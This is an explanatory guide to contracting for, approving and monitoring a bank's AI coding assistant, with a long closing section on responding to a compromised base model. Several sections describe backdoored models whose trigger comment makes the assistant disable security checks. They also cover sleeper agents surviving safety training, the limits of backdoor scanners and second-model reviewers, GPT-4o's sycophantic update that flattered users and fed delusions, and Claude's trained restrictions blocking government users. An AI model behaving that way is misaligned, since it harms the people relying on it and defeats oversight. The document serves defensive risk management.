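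A bank with a generous indemnity could still put code with a missing permission check into its payment system, because the indemnity doesn't reveal the flaw. However, a vendor that must pay for mistakes has more reason to look for them, and it may ignore a duty to report if there is no penalty for staying silent. The bank therefore needs both terms that give it information and terms that hold the vendor responsible, but if it can win only a few, it should usually start with the terms that give it information.

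Those are also the easier points to win. *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026), by the contract-review software company ThoughtRiver, lists terms on disclosure, audit, incidents and managing change as becoming standard. It lists accuracy warranties, liability for invented facts and copyright indemnities as still in dispute.

### What vendors usually offer

The most quoted figures on AI vendors' contracts come from TermScout, a company that rates and certifies technology contracts. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* compares a sample of AI vendors' contracts in TermScout's data with contracts for online software generally.

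| Term | AI vendors | Online software generally |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Caps the customer's liability | 38% | 44% |
| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Promises to comply with all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |
| Claims more rights over customers' data than the service needs | 92% | 63% |

Liability caps are nearly as common in ordinary software, so the bank should expect one from any vendor. The gap in documentation warranties matters more. If the vendor's documentation states that the assistant refuses 97% of dangerous commands, a documentation warranty would commit the vendor to that figure. Only about one AI vendor in six offers such a warranty.

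Mack does not say how many AI contracts were in the sample or how high the caps were. AI vendors may also be younger and smaller than software vendors in general, which could explain part of the difference. TermScout's *Evaluating AI Contract Terms When Standards Don't Exist* explains that the company leaves AI-specific clauses out of its ratings because the market has not yet settled on a norm to compare them with.

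*Terms of (Ab)Use* (2026) examined the consumer terms of six generative AI services as of November 2025. All six allowed the provider to change the service without prior notice, and none gave any assurance about quality. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) found that providers' terms sharply limit the money an injured user can recover, and proposed that lawmakers void some of the most one-sided provisions.

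Some vendors of coding tools require the customer to protect them against legal claims. According to *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026), Cursor's terms require users to indemnify the company against claims arising from unauthorised use, legal violations or content they submit, and JetBrains asks for an indemnity that also covers the tool's outputs. OpenAI offers business customers an indemnity for outputs, but not if the customer disabled or ignored the relevant safety features. A bank that relies on such an indemnity should make sure its engineers leave those features on.

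These are opening offers, and a large bank can often negotiate. A small company that accepts the vendor's terms online usually cannot.

### A warranty limited to what the vendor knows

Suppose the vendor offers this warranty: "To the vendor's knowledge, the assistant contains no backdoor and no behaviour that could seriously harm the bank."

In test case A, the vendor has never noticed the missing permission checks. The warranty is therefore true, and the bank has no claim under it even after a thief exploits one of the gaps. The result is the same in test case B if an outsider planted the backdoor through Northlake's training data. If one of the vendor's engineers planted it, the outcome depends on whose knowledge counts as the vendor's. Contracts often count only what a few named executives know, and those executives may know nothing about the backdoor.

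The warranty helps the bank more in test case C. The vendor knew when it signed that fine-tuning had weakened the model's refusals, so the bank can argue that the statement was false. The vendor might reply that a weaker refusal is not "behaviour that could seriously harm the bank". More specific wording would leave less to argue about: "The vendor has given the bank every test result on which the assistant did worse than its base model." The bank would still have to discover the missing result and prove that the vendor had it. But a careful company will ask its engineers whether such a statement is true before an executive signs it, and one of them may mention the test.

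The bank could ask for a warranty about what the vendor knows or would have known if it had run an agreed list of tests. A vendor that skipped the tests could not then use its ignorance as a defense. The warranty could cover test case A if the list included tasks in the bank's old in-house framework, but it would cover test case B only if one of the listed tests could detect the backdoor.

A warranty that doesn't depend on what the vendor knew would make the vendor pay in both cases. The main argument for putting this kind of cost on vendors is that a customer usually controls only how it uses an AI system and what data it enters (Business Law Today, 2024). But the vendor can fairly reply that it cannot see inside Heron 2 either, and that no practical test can prove a model has no backdoor. A vendor that readily gives this warranty may not understand it, or may have too little money to honor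 it.

### Four clauses for the coding assistant

The following clauses cover the information the bank most needs. A lawyer would have to turn them into contract language, and the periods and numbers are only starting points.

The first tells the bank what it is buying.

> The vendor will name every model the assistant is derived from, with its version, its developer and the hash of the file the vendor started with. It will also name every company that hosts the assistant. It will keep this list accurate throughout the contract.

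The vendor may object that its choice of base model is a trade secret, or that its agreement with the developer forbids disclosure. The bank does not need to publish the name, so the vendor could give it in confidence to a few people in the bank's security and legal teams. They must be free to search for warnings about the model and to tell the bank's regulators. If the vendor still refuses, the bank should probably choose another product for work on payment software.

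A second clause deals with changes.

> The vendor will give the bank 30 days' notice before it changes the model's weights, numerical precision, standing instructions or host. With the notice, it will send the results of the agreed tests on the new version. The bank may keep using the old version for 90 days.

These terms are difficult for the vendor, which may adjust its standing instructions every week, can't wait 30 days to fix a security hole, and has to pay for servers to keep an old version running. A reasonable compromise is to keep the 30-day notice for new weights and new hosts, accept a monthly log of changes to the instructions, and allow immediate emergency fixes if the vendor reports them within a day. The vendor could also shorten the 90 days, provided the bank has enough time to repeat its tests and decide whether to accept the new version.

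Test results and incidents belong together, because both concern problems the vendor already knows about.

> The vendor will run the agreed tests on every version and send the bank all the results. It will tell the bank within 72 hours if, at any customer, the assistant runs a command the user did not authorise, sends a password outside the customer's systems, or removes a security check.

The vendor will worry that the results could help attackers or competitors, and that its other customers expect confidentiality. It can show sensitive results in a meeting, as with the questionnaire, and describe incidents without naming the customer. Without the list of agreed tests, a duty to share results would favour a vendor that never ran any. The three listed incidents leave less room for argument than the words "serious" or "material" would.

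Ordinary breach clauses do not cover most of this. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that a supplier report breaches in time for the customer to meet its deadline, which is 72 hours for personal data breaches under EU data protection law. If the assistant removed a security check and nobody had yet exploited the gap, the vendor could truthfully report that no personal data had leaked.

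The last clause gives the bank a way to find what the vendor has missed.

> The bank and its specialists may test the assistant for harmful behaviour, including by trying to make it misbehave. They may share their findings with regulators and with the base model's developer at any time, and with the public after 90 days.

The vendor has legitimate concerns. An attack on a shared server could disrupt other customers, a tester could collect enough answers to train an imitation of the model, and criminals could use a published trigger. A separate copy of the assistant and a limit on the number of prompts deal with the first two. The vendor could also ask the bank to withhold details that would help an attacker, but it should not be able to veto the bank's conclusions. Anthropic accepted this limit with METR. If the vendor will not release its weights, a specialist acceptable to both sides could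 scan them on the vendor's machines.

### A liability cap against a plausible loss

Reworked, a trade publication, reports that major AI providers typically limit damages to the fees paid over the preceding 12 months and exclude consequential (indirect) losses, such as lost business. The bank pays its vendor 50 dollars a month for each of 1,000 engineers, or 600,000 dollars a year. If the vendor's contract has the same terms, that is the most the bank could recover in damages.

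Five months into the contract, thieves use a missing permission check to take money from customers' accounts. The bank reimburses the customers 2.5 million dollars and pays outside investigators 400,000. Its engineers then recheck 6,000 of the assistant's code changes. Each takes two hours at 100 dollars an hour, which adds 1.2 million and brings the total to 4.1 million dollars.

The bank has paid only five months of fees, so a cap based on fees already paid is $250,000. Suppose also that the contract treats the payments to customers as indirect losses and excludes them.

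| Terms | Loss the contract covers | Cap | Most the bank can recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees already paid; customers' losses excluded | $1.6 million | $250,000 | $250,000 (6% of the total) |
| Five times the annual fee; customers' losses excluded | $1.6 million | $3 million | $1.6 million (39%) |
| Five times the annual fee; customers' losses included | $4.1 million | $3 million | $3 million (73%) |

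A bank that negotiates only a higher cap ends up in the second row, where the exclusion still limits the payment, so it has to negotiate both the cap and the exclusion. It also has to show that the vendor broke a promise. If the only relevant promise is a warranty limited to what the vendor knew, the bank recovers nothing in any of the three rows for a flaw the vendor never noticed.

Vendors have a serious reason to resist high caps on this kind of product. Two hundred customers of the same size would pay the vendor 120 million dollars a year. If a flaw in Heron 2 hurt all of them at once, caps of 3 million dollars each would expose the vendor to claims of 600 million. The vendor could afford to compensate one customer for an ordinary accident, but claims from every customer at once could bankrupt it and leave each bank with a fraction of what it was owed. A possible compromise is a higher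 cap for a few failures within the vendor's control, such as hiding a test result or changing the model without notice, backed by insurance that the bank has checked.

### The developer that signed nothing

None of these clauses binds Northlake. The vendor downloaded Heron 2 under an open-weight licence. Such licences generally allow anyone who accepts their conditions to use, modify and redistribute the model. The conditions may require a company to keep a copyright notice, avoid certain uses or, as with Kimi K2.5, display the model's name in the largest products.

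The licence rarely includes any promise about quality. MIT and Apache 2.0, two software licences that developers also use for models, provide the material "as is", disclaim warranties and exclude liability for damage. These terms are understandable because developers give the weights away, and many would stop if they had to pay for every failure. But a vendor that has to compensate the bank for a flaw in Heron 2 will usually be unable to recover the money from Northlake.

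A disclaimer may not protect a developer that planted a backdoor itself, since courts in many countries will not let a company exclude liability for its own fraud. The bank would still have to prove who planted it, possibly in a foreign court.

The vendor can pass some duties on to its own suppliers. It pays the hosting company, so it can require the host to check the hash of the weights, keep logs and announce any change in numerical precision. A vendor that pays a developer for a commercial licence or hosted access can also ask for terms, although a small vendor will probably have to accept the developer's standard ones. A vendor that downloaded the weights for free has nothing to bargain with. No contract binds the people who wrote the web pages in Northlake's training data, including the attacker in test case B.

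The vendor cannot bind everyone in the supply chain, but it can promise to do certain work itself. It could agree to follow Northlake's announcements, warn the bank within two working days of any reported problem with Heron 2, and keep the original weights so that a specialist can examine them later. It controls all three, so it can't reasonably refuse on the ground that somebody else trained the model.

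### Duties under the EU AI Act

European law fills part of this gap. Under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must give companies that build products on their models documentation of what the models can and cannot do. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. Developers whose models were already on the EU market when the duty began have until August 2027 to comply.

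The documentation goes to the vendor, which builds the product, so the bank sees it only if the contract gives it a copy. The Act also exempts models under a free and open-source licence from the duty to provide this documentation, unless they are powerful enough to pose what it calls systemic risk. If Heron 2 qualifies for the exemption, Northlake must still publish a summary of the model's training data and have a copyright policy, but it does not have to give the vendor technical documentation.

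The vendor may have its own duties. Commission guidelines from 2025 treat a company that modifies a general-purpose model as the provider of a new one if the modification used more than about a third of the original's training compute. The company's duties then cover only what it changed. Ordinary fine-tuning would usually use far less compute than that. But Cursor has said that the base model accounted for only a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2, which would mean Cursor's own training used about three times as much as the original's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* advises buyers to record whether a supplier has Article 53 duties and to update the record when the model version changes.

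Article 25 covers high-risk systems, a legal category that includes systems for assessing a person's creditworthiness but would not normally include those for writing code. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. It is hard to see how a developer could make such agreements if it publishes weights for anyone to download and does not know which companies use them.

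The Act's rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring. A bank buying a product for such a use should therefore confirm which date is in force.

Article 25 could also make the bank itself responsible as the provider of a high-risk system if the bank adapted a general assistant to decide loan applications. The bank could not avoid this by naming the vendor as the provider in the contract. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) explains that a contract can divide tasks and liability between the parties, but it cannot override the legal roles that the Act gives them based on the facts.

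### Bank guidance and US government purchases

US bank regulators do not prescribe terms for AI contracts. Their *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships* advises a bank to negotiate rights to information and audit, to address the supplier's use of subcontractors, and to consider whether a liability cap is proportionate to the loss the bank might suffer. Given the figures above, a cap of $250,000 would be hard to defend. Two of these regulators, the Federal Reserve and the OCC, told banks in 2011 to validate the models they buy as well as those they build. But that guidance was written for methods that produce numerical estimates, so it fits a credit score much better than a coding assistant. The EU has gone further with binding rules for financial firms, and *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* highlights the provisions on written responsibilities, access rights, subcontracting and exit.

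The US government has more bargaining power than any bank, and it has been drafting a standard clause. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, published a first version in March 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026), it covered the sources and performance of AI systems and changes to them, and would have overridden sellers' commercial terms. The draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined American AI systems as those "developed and produced in the United States". It is unclear how that definition would apply to an American product such as Composer 2, which has a Chinese base model.

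GSA issued a revised clause on 17 June for contracts in which a language model processes government data. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that GSA retreated from a broad licence to use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose". The revision also let contractors keep trade secrets out of their documentation, and required written notice and a chance to fix a problem before the government could end a contract for cause. The clause was still a proposal, and Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes its obligations as substantial if GSA finalises it.

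The most ambitious part of the proposal concerns fourth parties. According to Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, the contractor would have to pass the requirements down its whole supply chain, including to developers and service providers that have no contract with the government. A developer that sells access to its model may agree in order to keep federal customers, but one that has already released its weights for free has much less reason to, so the contractor might have to choose a different model.

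### The dispute over Claude's restrictions

The phrase "any lawful use" was also central to a much larger dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, whose Claude models the Pentagon was already using. In January 2026 the US Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to put the phrase into its AI contracts. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In March Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

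The Pentagon's case against Anthropic went beyond the contract terms to include the company's influence over its own model. In a four-page memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could alter Claude's behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be operating a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors.

Hegseth relied on two laws, so the dispute went to two courts. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on one of the laws. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) found that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. Each new version replaced the old one only after the Pentagon and its cloud providers had tested it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. The court concluded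 that the designation was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism.

On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). That law defines a supply chain risk more broadly, as the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or deny its use. The majority noted that restrictions trained into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It also noted that a disagreement over whether Anthropic's terms allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure that the model would work when needed.

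The majority did not doubt Anthropic's intentions but held that they were irrelevant. It considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", in a passage quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Anthropic had argued that it had no remote switch to turn Claude off. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the court answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever.

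Judge Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at deceptive and subversive acts rather than restrictions a supplier states openly. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, agrees and warns that any contractor that enforces an unwelcome term could now face the same label. Anthropic's lawyer had told the court that the government could choose not to buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

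The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest because they interpret different laws. The appeals court had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower law. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request, based on its record in similar cases.

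An ordinary buyer is more exposed to its supplier than the Pentagon was. Anthropic had no access to the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's systems, but the bank's assistant runs on servers controlled by the vendor and its host, and either could change it overnight. The second clause protects the bank by giving it a notice period and the right to stay on a version it has already tested. The bank should also ask the vendor to list the tasks the assistant will refuse, since a refusal trained into the model may not appear in the contract.

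## Approving the model, limiting its access and handling changes

By the time it signs the contract, the bank knows which base model the assistant uses, has the vendor's test results and some of its own, and will hear about changes in advance. It still can't rule out a backdoor or a flaw that nobody has noticed, but it has to decide whether to approve the assistant, with or without limits, or refuse it.

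### Matching the decision to the role

The decision depends mostly on the worst thing the assistant could plausibly do in a role, and on whether the bank could undo it. For example, the bank can delete a bad test script but can't take back customer data that thieves have copied. The bank can therefore reach different decisions about the same assistant in different roles.

| Role | Worst plausible harm | Can the bank undo it? | Decision |
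|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts throwaway test scripts using invented data | Wasted time | Yes | Approve after a short questionnaire |
| Edits an internal reporting tool | Wrong figures for a few days | Mostly, by restoring the old version | Approve, with ordinary code review |
| Proposes changes to payment software | Stolen money and exposed customer data | Money partly, data not at all | Approve only with strict limits and after the bank's own tests |
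| Releases payment software without human approval | The same, possibly before anyone notices | Money partly, data not at all | Refuse |

In the first two roles, the bank can accept large gaps in its evidence because it could tolerate the consequences of a faulty model. For the third, it should refuse approval if the vendor won't name the base model or allow testing. The bank couldn't realistically obtain enough evidence to justify the fourth, because every test could miss a backdoor with a rare trigger.

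Official advice on AI agents is more cautious. CISA (2026) issued guidance with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, warning that agents may gain access they should not have and behave in ways nobody planned. According to *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026), the agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice rules out using agents for payment software. A bank that uses them anyway should name a senior person to accept the remaining risk.

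If the bank has a British arm, that arm answers to the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023) clarified what banks should document about vendor models. *Letter from Sarah Breeden and Sam Woods to Chancellor* (2026) states that the principles deliberately covered factors relevant to AI, and that industry responses had included concerns about the growing use of third-party models.

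The approval should list the model version, its role, its permissions, the known gaps in the evidence and an expiry date. Otherwise a model approved for test scripts can gradually come to be used for payment software under the same approval.

### Comparing a scan with tighter limits

Suppose the British arm puts the yearly chance of a triggered backdoor at 0.1% and the resulting loss at £20 million. The expected loss is 0.1% of £20 million, or £20,000 a year. The bank could pay a specialist to scan the model, then reject the model if the scan found a backdoor. Or it could narrow the assistant's permissions and review its work, so that a triggered backdoor would cost at most £1 million.

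| Measure | Calculation | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1% × £20 million | £20,000 |
| Scan that misses 12% of backdoors, if the backdoor is of a kind it can find | 0.1% × 12% × £20 million | £2,400 |
| Scan, if the backdoor is of any other kind | 0.1% × £20 million | £20,000 |
| Limits and review, whatever the kind | 0.1% × £1 million | £1,000 |
| Both, if the scan can find that kind | 0.1% × 12% × £1 million | £120 |

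The 12% is the miss rate of Microsoft's scanner in its main test. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed it mainly for fixed triggers, and it may fail when the trigger is a topic. Haselhorst and colleagues sampled 512 texts from their Harry Potter model, much as the scanner does in its first step, and only one was related to the backdoor. If only half of real backdoors were of a kind the scan could find, the expected loss with a scan would be £11,200.

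The expected loss with limits depends just as heavily on whether the cap holds. If the limits fail with probability *f* and the bank then loses the full £20 million, the expected loss is £1,000 + £19,000 × *f*. When *f* is 7.4%, the limits are no better than the scan at its best, and when *f* is 50%, the expected loss is £10,500.

The 0.1% is a guess, because nobody knows the true chance of a triggered backdoor. Changing it scales every row by the same proportion, so their order stays the same, but it affects how much the bank should spend. At 0.1%, the limits save £19,000 a year, which is less than 1,000 hours of an engineer's review time would cost. But review also catches ordinary mistakes, which are probably far more common than backdoors, so it is worth more than that saving. Adding a scan saves at most £880 a year if the limits always work, but could save £9,240 if they fail half the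 time, so a bank that doubts its reviewers has more reason to pay for a scan.

An average also doesn't show how bad the worst year would be. A large bank can absorb a £20 million loss, but a small payments company might not survive it, so the small company should pay more for a dependable cap than it would based on these figures.

### Whether reviewers catch subtle flaws

Permissions limit what the assistant can do itself, even when nobody is monitoring it, but they don't limit what the code it writes can do. Once an engineer approves a change to the payment system, the new code runs with that system's access. If a backdoor in the model causes the assistant to insert a weakness there, the £1 million cap depends on a reviewer noticing it.

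Developers often miss security problems in code written by AI assistants. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 coding sessions in which developers worked with these assistants. Only two developers caught security problems that the task had not mentioned. One saw that the AI's code took a user's identity from the request itself, which would have let anyone pose as somebody else. This flaw resembles the missing permission check in test case A. The other 12 developers either did not review for security or were satisfied with code that contained vulnerabilities.

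*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment with 150 participants in which asking code reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a checklist did not significantly improve detection further, even when it was tailored to the flaws in the code. The bank can therefore improve its reviews with little effort by asking reviewers to check security separately.

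Reviewers also need enough time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that set out to double its output with AI. Each reviewer handled about twice as many changes, and a larger share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. The share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat, which is some reassurance about quality, but this measure doesn't capture flaws that nobody has noticed.

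AI reviewers can do some of this work. In *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 265 real changes to software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. Nearly all the changes had introduced a vulnerability, and all had been merged before anyone reported the flaw. The models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the vulnerabilities. On average they found nearly three in four memory errors but only about half of the logic errors, which include missing permission checks. In 68% of misses, the model had flagged a file containing the flaw but described a different problem, so an engineer who followed the advice might have fixed the wrong thing.

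Those flaws were accidental, and an attacker could choose one that is harder to see. The £10,500 figure applies if the reviewer misses half of the inserted weaknesses and each miss costs the full £20 million. The bank can rely less on review by changing its own software to send every payment request through one central permission check, in code the assistant cannot edit. A missing check elsewhere would then do much less damage.

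### Limiting what the assistant can reach

Least privilege means giving a person or program only the access its task requires. For the bank, this means running the assistant in a separate workspace that holds only the code for the current task, allows only a short list of commands, and has no outside connections except to the vendor's service. The assistant can propose a change but cannot approve or release it. The workspace contains no real passwords or customer records, so a hijacked assistant has little to steal, although it can still use the vendor's service to leak the source code it reads.

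| Limit | Test case A: missing permission checks | Test case B: backdoor | Test case C: undisclosed weak refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate workspace | No help, because the flaw leaves with the code | Stops direct damage to live systems | Confines the damage from a dangerous command |
| No real passwords or customer data | No help | Leaves the assistant little to send out | Leaves less for a dangerous command to expose |
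| Human approval before release | May catch the missing check | May catch an inserted weakness | Little help with commands that have already run |
| Logs outside the assistant's control | Show which changes to recheck | Show where the trigger appeared, once someone knows it | Show which dangerous commands it ran |

The bank will need logs if a problem comes to light months later, although they won't prevent one by themselves. They should record the model version, the files the assistant read, the commands it ran, the changes it proposed and who approved each change. The assistant must not be able to edit the logs.

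These limits make an assistant less useful because it can't install a package or look up documentation, and engineers may paste code into an unapproved tool instead. They will be less tempted to do so if they can quickly request extra access that covers one task and expires automatically.

### When a second model helps

A second model can review the assistant's code, but this helps most when its mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's, and models tend to miss the same flaws. Yang and colleagues tested eight models on 265 flawed changes, and all eight missed the flaw in 23 of them. If the models had erred independently, this would have happened about once in 5,400 changes. The three leading models together found about nine in ten flaws, and the other five added very little.

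*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in multiple-choice tests. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between two different kinds of AI judge, and the correlation persisted in vendors' higher tiers.

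Using a different model as a second reviewer can still be worthwhile. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text written by one model. Two reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by a strong model from another company found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the second model, so the gain may have come from the second model being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. A cheap, lightweight reviewer from another company did no better than the original model.

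For test case B, the reviewing tool's base model matters more than its brand. If the tool also descends from Heron 2, it will read the same file, with the same trigger comment, and may not report that the assistant has switched off a security check. The bank can check for shared lineage by comparing the entries in the two vendors' bills of materials. Even separate base models could share a backdoor if both developers collected the attacker's tutorials from the web. Conventional tools that search code for known weaknesses avoid the risk of a shared backdoor, but they would need custom rules for the bank's in-house framework.

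### Changes under the same name

A developer may offer a fixed version of a model or a general name that switches to newer versions without notice. The bank should insist on a fixed version, because its test results apply only to the version it tested.

A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same, as happened with GPT-4o in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company had made five major updates to the model in ChatGPT within a year. The April update made the model sycophantic, so that it flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. Its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

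OpenAI's standard tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and the company launched it anyway. It later concluded that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem. One of them rewarded answers that users gave a thumbs-up.

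The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model was praising almost any idea and supporting delusions. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night as a stopgap and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

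A fixed model version would not have been enough in a more recent case. Users of Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, complained in March and April 2026 that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product around the models:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the assistant faster. It reversed this on 7 April after users objected.
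- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the assistant's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which made the assistant forgetful. It fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which made the code worse. It removed the instruction on 20 April.

The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and engineers took more than a week to find its cause. The instruction had passed weeks of internal testing, and only broader tests during the investigation showed a 3% drop. Anthropic said the users who sent in specific examples had made the fixes possible. The bank should therefore keep the whole product on a fixed version where it can, including its instructions and reasoning settings, and give its engineers an easy way to report odd behaviour.

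The bank should also keep its own test set and run it on every new version of the model before accepting that version. The set should include tasks that need a permission check in the old framework, dangerous commands the assistant should refuse, a sample of everyday work, and every failure the bank has already seen. The bank should keep the tasks private so that the vendor can't train on them, and set the pass mark before it sees the results.

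A set of a few hundred tasks will reveal a large fall in quality but not a small one. Detecting a fall from 80% to 77% would take about 2,900 tasks per version if each version is tested on a separate sample, although testing both on the same tasks can reduce that number. The sycophancy case also shows that a test set can miss changes in behaviour that its tasks don't measure, so a few engineers should work with each new version before everyone else gets it.

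Running a small part of the set every day can also reveal changes the vendor didn't announce. The model name in a log may not reveal them. Song's records, for example, show which model the experiment requested but not which version produced the response.

The bank's own changes need the same care. If a manager gives the assistant access to a new database, the model stays the same but the worst the assistant could do has changed, so the original approval no longer applies.

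### When the base model turns out to be compromised

Suppose a researcher reports the backdoor in Heron 2, and the bank's bills of materials show that the coding assistant and a document-search tool use the model. The bank should also ask staff whether anyone has downloaded Heron 2 directly, because a vendor's bill would not show that.

The bank then suspends the affected uses. For the assistant, that means cutting off its access to code and networks and replacing any password it could have read. The bank should also save its logs and ask the vendor and the host to keep the exact model files. If the host overwrites the model with a new one, investigators lose the best evidence of what the old model did.

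Going back to an earlier version worked for OpenAI because the earlier GPT-4o did not have the new fault. The bank won't have that option if every version of the assistant came from the March release of Heron 2. Its engineers may have to work without an assistant for a while, so the bank should find out before an emergency whether they can.

Suspending the assistant does not fix code it has already written. Rechecking 6,000 changes at two hours each would take 12,000 hours. If the bank has logs of the files the assistant read, it can search for the trigger comment. If the comment appeared during only 40 of those changes, the bank can recheck them first, which would take 80 hours. It should then search for similar comments, because part of a trigger is sometimes enough to activate a backdoor, and check whether anyone has already exploited the weaknesses it finds.

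The vendor will probably offer to retrain the model. Training mainly changes how a model responds to the kinds of input it sees during training, so the harmful response may survive if its trigger never appears there. The backdoors in Anthropic's sleeper agents survived standard safety training. Once the trigger is known, the vendor can train the model to ignore it, but the model may still respond to a slightly different version. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that retraining is expensive and often needs adjusting for each model.

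Researchers are making progress on removing backdoors. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a training method that improved removal in the models tested, without knowledge of the trigger. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) and *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) also address removal. For now, the bank should treat a retrained Heron 2 as a new and suspect model. The bank could use it for test scripts again fairly soon, but work on payment software should wait for a different base model.

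That replacement can take months. The vendor has to choose another base model, repeat its fine-tuning and rewrite the instructions it had adjusted for Heron 2. The bank then has to repeat its own tests and possibly renegotiate the contract. If it changes vendors instead, it starts a new assessment, which ProcessUnity's survey suggests could take four months or more. A bank that can't do without an assistant for that long should approve a second one in advance, built on a different base model, and run its test set on both.
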